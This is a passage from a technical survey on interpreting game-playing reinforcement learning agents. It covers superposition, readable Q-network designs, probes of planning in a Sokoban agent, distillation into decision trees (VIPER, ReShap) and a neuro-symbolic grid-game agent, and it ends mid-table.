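Studying the 512 activations one at a time often fails to show what each neuron detects, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as responding to many unrelated features. A single feature can also be spread over many neurons, which is called a distributed code.

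One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that polysemantic neurons then follow by simple counting, since there are not enough neurons to give each feature its own. Here is an invented case with two neurons and three features from Seaquest:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
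| Diver on board | 1 | 0 |
| Oxygen low | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Shark close | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's row and adding the results. If only the oxygen is low, the reading for "oxygen low" is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a layer that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. But a person who looks only at neuron 1 will see it react to divers, oxygen and sharks. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that superposition works when features are rarely active and the network can tolerate some interference.

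A layer can contain both mixed (polysemantic) neurons and cleanly readable ones, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found in a small artificial network. Much current work assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space, like the rows in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis with good support for some concepts and substantial evidence against it for others.

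*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from games. It studied Leela Chess Zero, a network that picks strong moves even without searching ahead. The researchers trained replacement layers to imitate the original ones using many possible features, only a few of which can be active at once. Three chess players then rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each neuron or feature responded to one kind of situation. Single neurons averaged 2.05, and the sparse features that replaced them averaged 4.15.

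Testing neurons one at a time can be misleading even when only a few are active. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that plays Pong at expert level with only three active neurons in one layer. One neuron's activation barely differed between situations that called for different actions, yet removing it cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. The paper attributes this to the neuron encoding the expected reward, which PPO estimates from the same neurons it uses to choose actions. But PPO's reward estimate doesn't affect its moves after training, so removing the neuron must have lowered the score by changing the policy output. A more likely explanation is that the neuron matters in combination with the other two.

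### A Q-network with stored keys

Other researchers changed the network so that it would be easier to read. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, replaced the last part of a DQN with a table of keys and values. Each action has its own set of keys, which are lists of 256 numbers that the network learns. Each key has a fixed value, drawn at random between −25 and 25 before training. The network turns the screen into 256 numbers of its own, written h, and compares them with every key kᵢ for an action:

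wᵢ = exp(h · kᵢ) / sum over all j of exp(h · kⱼ)

Q(s, a) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1, so the Q-value is a weighted average of the fixed values. If the weights for a screen are 0.7 on a key with value 20, 0.2 on one with value 10 and 0.1 on one with value −5, the Q-value is 14 + 2 − 0.5 = 15.5. So a key for "right" with value 25 represents the states in which the agent's estimated return from going right is 25.

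Annasamy and Sycara also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from h. Feeding it a key instead produces a picture of what that key represents, independent of any particular screen. In Ms. Pacman, the pictures contained yellow blobs in many places, which the researchers took to be remembered positions of Pacman. If so, the agent goes right when Pacman is at one of the positions stored for "right".

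To check the decoded pictures, they used a second procedure that compared the current screen with the pictures, instead of comparing h with the keys, and picked an action from the result. Its choice matched the agent's about 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions. The pictures therefore contain some information about the agent's choices but do not explain most of them. Agreement of 80 or 90% would have been good evidence that the network memorises arrangements of objects. The decoder's training data included no keys, which may explain part of the shortfall.

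Changing the game gave better evidence of memorisation. Annasamy and Sycara added one pellet next to a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on with its practised moves, and its weights suggested that it was very confident. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to shoot from the far left, which worked against a triangular formation of ships. When Annasamy and Sycara turned the triangle upside down, the agent did the same and failed to clear the ships. They concluded that the network's features are shallow and that it had overfitted to its training sequences without learning how Pacman, pellets and ghosts relate to one another.

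These are a few hand-made cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the agent would fail. The network was also modified and had trained for 10 million frames, a twentieth of the standard run. Still, the cases show a kind of failure that we would miss by looking only at the training score, since an agent can score highly by repeating sequences that worked before.

After 10 million frames, the network with keys outscored a Double DQN in all eight games tested, with 6,132 against 2,251 in Ms. Pacman. Some of that gain may come from its different method of exploration. It also took about twice as long to train. When Annasamy and Sycara gave the decoder's accuracy ten times more weight in training, the pictures became clearer but the Ms. Pacman score fell to 3,245.

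### Rainbow with region attention

In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) wanted the network to show which parts of the screen it relies on. They started from Rainbow, an agent that adds six later improvements to DQN. Rainbow's convolutional layers end in a 7-by-7 grid, with 64 numbers at each position. A small added module scores each position, turns the scores into weights and multiplies each position's 64 numbers by its weight. The agent computes two sets of weights this way and adds the two weighted grids before computing Q-values. To display each set, Yang and colleagues highlight the pixels that most affect its highest score and call the highlighted area a "gaze".

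In the racing game Enduro, one gaze usually followed the player's car and the other moved along the road, where it picked out cars ahead. The exceptions were more informative:

- With 13 cars left to pass, the second gaze moved from the road to the counter. Yang and colleagues call this "counting down".
- After passing enough cars, the agent stopped driving, because further passes earn nothing until the next day. Both gazes were on the flags that mark completion. They call this "slacking".
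- Shortly before the new day, the agent began driving again, with one gaze on the mountains and sky. They infer that it recognised the colours of dawn.

The network uses these weights in its calculation, so they are more likely to be faithful to it than a picture produced afterwards by a separate method. But they give only a location, and the later layers can use the information from there in any way. Each of the 49 grid positions draws on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, about 18% of the screen. The agent's driving did not noticeably change during "counting down", so a gaze can shift without any visible effect on play. Yang and colleagues relied on watching the gazes for their dawn explanation, which could be tested simply by repainting the sky. Importance maps have misled researchers about Pong agents, as a later section describes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement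 Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) warn against storytelling from a few such maps and cite a 2020 finding that researchers had tested only 7% of their interpretability claims by experiment.

The agent with the added module outscored Yang and colleagues' own run of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied it in Pong. In Seaquest, it scored 245,307 to Rainbow's 73,601.

*Prism* (2026) makes DQN and PPO agents for a board game assign each position to one of a set of numbered concepts before they choose a move. Replacing the assigned concept with another changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. How often the agent used a concept was a poor guide to its importance. Removing the most common one, used in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while removing one used in 15.4% lowered it by 48.2. These results show that the concepts affect play, but a person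 still has to work out what each numbered concept means.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed analyses of game-playing networks are of agents other than Q-networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves. It has a memory and processes each screen in three rounds before acting.

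Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, whether, and in which direction, it will next push a box off that square. They tested this with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums fitted to predict a property from a network's activations. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square. It predicted future pushes far better than a probe that used the raw board, so the information came from the agent's processing. A similar probe recovered the agent's future path. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

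They then changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's numbers for "never" to the activations on the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Changed plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
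| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This kind of evidence, which the t-SNE maps lacked, shows that the difficulty of interpreting a deep network is a matter of degree.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent of the same design in more detail. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, each a grid of activations laid over the board, and labeled 75 of them. Many stand for a single direction of movement, so individual units can be readable. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers also found the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. Making those weights 1.4 times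 larger let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

They compare the path channels to a Q-function, because strong activations favour a move and obstacles send negative activations back along the path. The resemblance is incomplete because the activations do not fall as the path gets longer, even though every step in Sokoban loses the agent 0.1 points. The agent prefers short routes because they connect to a target first.

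### Tests of value networks

The recent study most similar to work on Q-networks examines the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited game states one detail at a time and recorded how the estimate changed. A diamond is worth collecting only if the player has an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of the tested states, the estimate was higher with both present than with either one alone or neither. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

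Giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in 89.1% of the tested pairs of states, even when the surroundings came from early in the game. The agent has no memory, and it apparently uses its inventory as a rule of thumb for how many rewards are left. This test is a larger, more systematic version of Annasamy and Sycara's experiment with an extra pellet. The method needs only the network's output, so it would work on a DQN, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the estimate, only what the estimate depends on.

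What an Atari agent's network learned to predict may affect whether its activations contain readable facts about the game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined networks trained to predict future screens of Breakout and Pong. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position almost perfectly. In a preliminary test, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) found that probes did poorly on PPO agents, which learn from reward alone. A Q-network also learns from reward alone, so training doesn't directly reward it for tracking anything that doesn't affect the score.

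The best example of tracing a single decision comes from chess. Lin and colleagues chose a position in which Leela could checkmate in one move but assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%. Switching off one feature, which detects the player's own pawn on a particular square, raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They traced the low probability to Leela giving too much weight to defence. They could not interpret some features, and the simple rules they wrote for certain tactical features were right only about 70% of the time.

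No comparable study of an Atari Q-network's circuits or sparse features seems to exist. The architecture may be part of the reason. The Sokoban and chess networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, so a researcher knows where to look for information about a box or a pawn. In a DQN, objects move across coarse, overlapping patches of the screen, and the next layer mixes all the patches into 512 numbers that don't correspond to positions on the screen.

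## Replacing a Q-network with a decision tree or a formula

Many researchers avoid having to read a Q-network's weights by distilling the network into a second, readable policy. Of the 34 distillation works Saulières counts, half produce decision trees, five produce programs, and two produce equations.

The obvious way to distil a network into a tree is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording the network's games and fitting the tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to states that the network never reached. The recordings contain no examples of those states, so the tree is likely to make further mistakes there.

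### How VIPER trains a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER, in which the tree itself plays during training. It builds on an earlier algorithm, DAgger, and works like this:

1. The network plays some games, and the algorithm stores each state with the network's action.
2. A standard tree-building program fits a tree to the stored pairs.
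3. The tree plays some games. For every state it reaches, the algorithm records the action that the network would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs to the store, draws a new training sample from the whole store, and fits a new tree. It then goes back to step 3.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

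DAgger treats every stored state alike. VIPER's sample favours states in which a mistake would be expensive. It draws each state s in proportion to this weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the Q-value of the network's own choice, and the minimum runs over all the actions. Here are two invented states from Pong:

| State | Up | Stay | Down | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball moving away | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 |
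| Ball about to pass above the paddle | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.80 | 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 |

VIPER samples the second state 30 times as often as the first. A small tree can't copy the network in every state, and this weighting leads to a tree whose few branches are used where they affect the score.

Bastani and colleagues motivate this with an artificial corridor. A trapdoor near the left end leads to the largest prize, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and take the trapdoor. Suppose the only policies simple enough to use are "always left" and "always right". "Always left" differs from the best policy only at the trapdoor, but it walks past and earns nothing. "Always right" earns the slightly smaller prize, even though it differs from the best policy almost everywhere. A method that minimizes the number of disagreements with the best policy would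 choose "always left".

The corridor argument measures how much harm a policy's actual mistake does. VIPER's weight is cruder, because it uses the worst possible action. It wouldn't help in this corridor, because trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the game, which gives every square between the two ends the same weight. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the weighting produces better trees.

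### A tree that plays Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the opponent, and the final score ranges from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues used a DQN as the teacher, which played from screen images and averaged a perfect 21.0 over 50 games.

The tree's inputs are the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's own paddle. They do not include the screen image or any information about the opponent. The paper calls these inputs a seven-dimensional state, although it lists eight.

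These inputs are an object-centric state. A tree that instead tested the DQN's 28,224 brightness values would be no easier to understand than the network. But the object-centric tree doesn't show how the DQN finds the ball in the picture, and another program has to find the ball before the tree can play.

Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, with and without the weighting:

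| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree, with 384 tests and 385 end points, matched the DQN's perfect score. A tree with only a sixth as many nodes scores 20, one point less. For a simulated running robot, with a PPO network as the teacher, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but shows that they are still larger than necessary for how well they play.

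### Proofs about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because trees are easier to verify than networks. For Atari Pong, they verified only robustness, computing at five randomly chosen states how far the inputs could all shift before the tree might choose a different action. These distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than three seconds to compute. For comparison, they trained a network with the same inputs by another method and ran a verification tool on it. The tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

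So small errors in the measured positions would not change the tree's move in those five states. Proving the much stronger claim that the tree always wins would require exact equations for how the ball and paddles move in the Atari game, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have.

Bastani and colleagues proved more about a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The teacher was a network trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO, so again it was not a DQN. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. They then wrote the tree and the game's physics as one logical formula and used a solver to search for a way the tree could lose. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it.

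They traced the fault to a region of states in which the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to override that action. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds. The fault had not shown up in fifty perfect games. They could not have repaired a network this way, because it has no single test to add.

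### Shapley values

Another group of methods begins by measuring how much each input contributes to the network's choice. They use the *Shapley value*, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features of a state, and the earnings are the policy's output:

φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

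Here n is the number of features, and v(C) is the policy's average output when only the features in the set C are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in C come before feature i. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over every order of revealing the features one by one.

Take an invented state with two features, in which a policy moves up with probability 0.9:

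| Known features | Average probability of "up" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 |
| Ball height | 0.5 |
| Paddle height | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Revealing the ball height adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The paddle height adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.9. But the two values don't contain the rule that connects the heights to the move, and they would be different in another state.

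### From SILVER to ReShap

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 to turn Shapley values into a policy. They designed it for simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. SILVER groups states by their Shapley values, finds states on the boundary between the groups, and fits a linear formula to them.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended this to Atari games. They computed Shapley values for the 16 numbers that their networks compress the screen into. In Ms Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they sorted the states into nine clusters. They then picked one boundary state for each pair of clusters and labeled it with the network's action. Nine clusters make 36 pairs, so they fitted each tree or formula to just 36 examples.

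Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, kept the games and most of the set-up but dropped the clusters and boundary states. They recorded 1,000 games played by each network and fitted the readable policy to every state in them. ReShap still computes Shapley values to show which features matter, but they don't affect the tree. The method is therefore behaviour cloning, and the tree never plays during training as it does in VIPER. When Kohler and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025, behaviour cloning produced worse policies than DAgger on control tasks and simulated robots.

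Qian and colleagues fitted three kinds of readable policy. One was a decision tree. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and takes the action with the largest. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. This table gives each policy's return as a share of the return of the DQN it imitates:

| Readable policy | Ms Pac-Man | RoadRunner | Lunar Lander |
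| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | about 100% | 98.9% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 87.1% | 90.5% | 198.4% |
| Linear regression | 41.9% | about 0% | −1,471% |

The failure of linear regression was to be expected, because action numbers are only labels. In Ms Pac-Man, up is 1, right is 2 and left is 3, so a formula whose output falls midway between up and left will select right. The Shapley values for a DQN have the same problem, because Qian and colleagues' definition for a policy with a single chosen action averages the action numbers.

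The tree's result in Ms Pac-Man looks much better, but it is measured as a share of the network's return, so it depends on how well the network plays. A third network in the study, trained by a method called A2C, chose the same action in every state of Ms Pac-Man, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. In Qian and Zhao's earlier version, the policies fitted to 36 examples scored only slightly below their DQN, which may mean the DQN also played fairly simply.

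### A formula over numbered features

This is ReShap's linear formula for the Ms Pac-Man DQN, with the coefficients rounded:

f = 4.79 − 0.44x₁ − 0.33x₂ − 0.14x₃ − 0.85x₄ + 1.31x₆ − 0.67x₇ − 0.67x₈ + 1.47x₉ − 0.37x₁₁ + 1.88x₁₂ − 0.44x₁₃ + 2.19x₁₄ + 0.29x₁₅ − 1.05x₁₆

Anyone can work this out by hand in a minute or two, so it is simulatable in Lipton's sense. But a reader learns almost nothing from it about how the agent plays, because nobody knows what x₁₄ measures. It could respond to a nearby ghost, a corner of the maze, or several unrelated things. Both papers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning.

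Qian and colleagues also used a language model to describe the policies in words. For one move by the tree that imitates their PPO agent, the explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This repeats the tree's tests without adding anything about the game.

The formula does show that this policy ignores x₅ and x₁₀, since neither appears in it. The tree's score also suggests that the 16 numbers contain enough information to play about as well as the DQN. But the tree replaces only the last step. The convolutional layers that produce those numbers still have to run, and they contain most of the network's weights. To find out what x₁₄ means, someone would have to examine the network with methods like those in the previous section.

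In Lunar Lander, the inputs are named physical quantities such as height and speed. One path through the PPO agent's tree is, in effect, a rule to fire the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. A reader can judge whether that rule is sensible. The method is the same as in Ms Pac-Man, so the readability comes from the inputs.

Qian and colleagues also pruned the trees to three levels for printing, but the scores come from the full versions. A tree with three levels has at most eight end points, too few to include all nine of Ms Pac-Man's actions.

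### Weighting the actions

VIPER's weights determine which states matter most, but within a state its tree-fitting step treats all wrong actions alike. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, take the size of each mistake into account through the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the invented Pong state where the ball is about to pass above the paddle, the advantages are 0 for up, −1.0 for staying and −1.5 for down. EXPLAIN trains a policy with one weighted sum per action. It raises the probability of actions with a high advantage while keeping all the probabilities close to the network's, and a setting controls the balance. It needs only a fixed set of recorded games with their Q-values, whereas VIPER has to run the network on each new state.

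Dispoto and colleagues tested this on a DQN that balances a pendulum. They gave it 100 actions, with roughly four producing each force. Plain imitation penalises a policy for choosing a different action from the DQN's, even when both produce the same force. With three to ten recorded games, including the advantage raised the average score and made the results more consistent. Plain imitation was enough in a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm.

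The MountainCar policy has two weights for each of its 50 actions, or 100 in all. The three-action MountainCar program in the first section has six. Both have the same form, but the larger one is much harder to understand.

Their most readable result came from a trading agent trained by Q-learning with an ensemble of trees instead of a neural network. The extracted policy amounted to one rule: buy if traders are bidding for more units than others are offering at the best prices, and sell if they are bidding for fewer. The usual importance scores did not reveal this rule because they marked most of the agent's inputs as important. The rule is profitable only if trading costs nothing, as in the simulation. Dispoto and colleagues did not test any Atari games, and they acknowledge that linear policies may be too limited for more complex behaviour.

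### How small and readable the policies are

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, consider VIPER's trees too large to be interpretable. The trees are large partly because each test uses only one number. A good Pong policy compares the ball's height with the paddle's, and a tree that can't subtract one from the other has to approximate the comparison with a long series of tests, such as whether the ball is above 40, whether the paddle is below 40, and whether the ball is above 50.

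Their method, INTERPRETER, also allows tests on the difference between two quantities, and converts the finished tree into a Python program. It removes inputs that never change, which cut Seaquest's inputs from 172 to 54. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. Trees that could test only one quantity at a time scored far below the teachers, even at the larger sizes tested. In Tennis, no program matched its teacher.

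The teachers in those Atari games were PPO networks, and the programs got exact object positions from the console's memory. Kohler and colleagues also found that weighting states as VIPER does made no difference to the size of the trees in Pong. That contradicts Bastani and colleagues, but a PPO network has no Q-values, so the weights had to come from its action probabilities. When Kohler and colleagues used DQNs as the Atari teachers in a 2025 study, the weighted version did better than plain DAgger. The weighting may therefore help only when the teacher has good Q-values.

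The 2025 study provides the broadest evidence on policy size and score. It produced about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks. About 400 of the policies were for Atari games. The researchers rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python operations before measuring it, because optimised software made policies of very different sizes take about the same time to run.

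Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, where the state has 20 numbers, by scoring at least 14. None solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers and the target was a modest 2,000 points. On average, the Atari policies did not match their DQNs' scores. But more readable policies did not always score lower. In Pong, simpler policies succeeded where more complex ones failed, perhaps because a simple policy can copy fewer accidental details. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex the good policies were. A later section describes how rules multiply in games with more objects.

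These figures all measure programs, and there is much less evidence about people. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies that found people understood trees more easily than equations, but those studies used classification models, which make single predictions rather than play games. The 2025 measurements agree with those studies only in part. Trees need less time per decision than small neural networks, but a small network can take up less space than a tree.

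Qian and Zhao tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and ReShap reports a similar study with 50. Participants received a tree for Ms Pac-Man and the feature values of four states, worked out the tree's action in each, and rated how much they trusted it. This tests whether people can follow a tree's branches, and they could get every answer right without learning whether the agent avoids ghosts.

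The four questions in ReShap's version also don't match its tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. The questions fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, which tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds in the thousands, so the answers can't show whether people can follow the newer tree.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

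A distilled tree can replace the network or help explain it, and these uses require different evidence. A tree that replaces the network needs a good score and, ideally, a proof that it is safe. It doesn't have to agree with the network, which was only a source of training examples. A tree used to explain the network has to match the network's choices, even where other choices would score better.

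In the toy Pong game, the network did not have the fault that the solver found in the tree. Someone who read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network misses balls near the edge. The later proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't apply to the network either, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults.

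In RoadRunner and Lunar Lander, agreement with the DQN was also a poor guide to how well a policy played. In RoadRunner, a tree from Qian and Zhao's study outscored its DQN but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. In Lunar Lander, ReShap's tree agreed with the DQN in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the DQN's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice as much as the tree. Logistic regression is therefore the better replacement, though neither policy dependably explains the DQN. Methods that weight mistakes by how much return they lose favour replacement over explanation, since they accept disagreement wherever it loses little return.

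The tree for Atari Pong has no input for the opponent's paddle, so even perfect agreement with the DQN would not show which objects the DQN responds to. If the DQN had relied on that paddle instead of the ball, the tree would still have described the DQN's moves in terms of the ball. Readable policies that included the opponent as an input later revealed this kind of shortcut in Pong.

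## A network that perceives and a symbolic learner that acts, in a grid game

The trees and formulas in the previous section were copies of a trained network. An agent can also be partly symbolic from the start, with a neural network that finds the objects on the screen and a separate learner that chooses moves based only on those objects. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan proposed this division and built a small prototype in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

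The test game is simple enough that we can follow a decision from the picture to the move. The agent appears as a plus sign and moves up, down, left or right among crosses and circles. It gains 1 point for reaching a cross and loses 1 for reaching a circle, and the object then disappears. Two of the game's four variants have only circles, and the other two have both shapes. Within each pair, one variant has the objects in a fixed grid and the other scatters them at random in every new game.

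### The proposal

Garnelo and colleagues wanted to fix four weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning: it needs a lot of data, a network trained on one task often fails on a very similar one, it doesn't plan, and people can't easily tell why it makes its choices. They traced several of these to the way a Q-network generalises. A person who has played Pong quickly notices that Breakout also has a paddle and a ball, but a DQN has to build up a statistical picture of each game from its pixels and can't represent that similarity.

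Their design has a *neural back end*, which turns the picture into symbols, and a *symbolic front end*, which learns what to do given those symbols. Older symbolic AI had only the front end. Programmers wrote the symbols by hand, so a symbol such as "ball" was connected to actual balls only in the programmer's mind. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

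Harnad also suggested a hybrid. A neural network would connect the name "horse" to horses by learning the features that distinguish them from everything else. If "stripes" were connected in the same way, someone who knew that "zebra" means a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra on first sight. But Garnelo and colleagues' prototype has a separate symbolic module, which Harnad did not want. This front end receives a finished list of objects and can't go back to the picture to correct a mistake.

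The full proposal is much more ambitious than the prototype. It includes a logical language that can express uncertainty, learned rules about causes and effects, and planning with those rules. Garnelo and colleagues write that the prototype "barely scratches the surface" of this proposal.

### From pixels to related objects

The back end is a convolutional *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress pictures and then redraw them. It learned from 5,000 randomly generated, unlabeled pictures of the game's objects. The network is very shallow, which is enough for three shapes on a plain background. It has one convolutional layer, one layer that reduces the resolution, and the layers that redraw the picture.

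A program then processes each frame in four stages:

1. It finds the pixels at which the autoencoder's features respond most strongly, and keeps those above a threshold. Ideally this leaves one pixel per object.
2. It compares the responses of all the features at that pixel with those of the object types it already has. If one is close enough, the object gets that type. Otherwise the program creates a new type.
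3. It matches the objects in this frame with those in the previous frame, so that each object keeps an identity over time.
4. It replaces the positions on the screen with positions relative to other nearby objects, and records how these change between frames.

The third stage relies on the common-sense assumption that objects persist. For each possible match between an object in one frame and an object in the next, the program computes a likelihood:

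L = w₁ × 1/(1 + d) + w₂ × T + w₃ × 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, and T is the probability, learned from earlier frames, that an object of the first type turns into one of the second. ΔN is the difference in how many neighbours the two objects have, and the researchers set the weights w by hand. Suppose all three weights are 1/3 and T is 0.95. A candidate one cell away with the same number of neighbours gets (0.5 + 0.95 + 1)/3 = 0.82. One three cells away with one extra neighbour gets (0.25 + 0.95 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57, so the program picks the nearer candidate. Type 0 means "non-existent", so a cross changes from its own type to type 0 when the agent collects it.

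The types are only numbers, so a person has to look at the pictures to learn that type 2, for example, is the cross. The features in ReShap's Ms Pac-Man formula were also only numbers, but nobody could work out what they stood for. Here there are only three types, and each corresponds to a visible object.

### One Q-table for each pair of types

The symbolic front end learns by ordinary Q-learning, but with a separate table for each pair of object types. It therefore contains no rules or logic, and it chooses actions by estimated future reward, as a DQN does. A DQN's state is a stack of four pictures, and the network has to learn how similar two such stacks are. The front end instead uses a relation between two objects as its state, such as "a cross two cells above the agent", and looks up the same entry wherever on the screen that relation occurs.

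To choose a move, the agent looks up every relation that currently applies, adds up the Q-values for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum. Only the agent moves in this game, so every relevant table involves the agent and another object.

In this example with invented numbers, there is a cross two cells above the agent and a circle immediately to its right. The discount factor is 0.9, and each row has the values that Q-learning would reach if that object were alone on the screen:

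| Relation | Up | Down | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross two cells above | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Circle one cell to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −0.27 |

The agent moves up, and the rows that were added together show why. The circle's row has the same value for up, down and left, so the cross alone accounts for the preference for up over down and left. Right is last because of the circle. Garnelo and colleagues explain actions in the same way. If the agent moves up towards a positive object, they write, the table for that object will show a positive value for going up. A DQN's output for this screen would be a single row of four numbers, like the bottom row here, and the two rows above it would not exist anywhere in the network.

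Suppose the circle were one cell above the agent, between it and the cross. Up would then total 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10, and the other three actions would tie at 0.73. After moving left or right, though, the agent can reach the cross in three more moves, while after moving down it needs five because the circle still blocks the direct path. The sum can't reflect this difference because no table has an entry for a cross *behind a circle*. The tables are easy to read partly because they leave out such combinations.

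The rows are also hard to interpret because the update uses the agent's whole reward for that step, r, in every relevant table. Suppose the agent earns a point by moving right onto a cross while a circle is two cells above. The update to the circle table then also credits that point to moving right under a circle. The tables do determine the agent's choice, so we can correctly trace a decision back to an object, but that object may not be the source of the expected reward.

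### Results against DQN

Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents on each variant for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps. Every tenth epoch, they tested the agents on ten games of 200 steps. Scores rose during the first few hundred epochs and then levelled off.

They didn't think the score alone was enough, because gains and losses cancel out. An agent that collects ten crosses and nine circles has the same score as one that collects a single cross and nothing else, though only the second seems to distinguish the shapes. For the comparison with DQN, they therefore reported the share of collected objects that were crosses. An agent that ignores the shapes should get about 50%. The approximate results were:

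| Training layout | Test layout | Hybrid | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | 70% | 100% |
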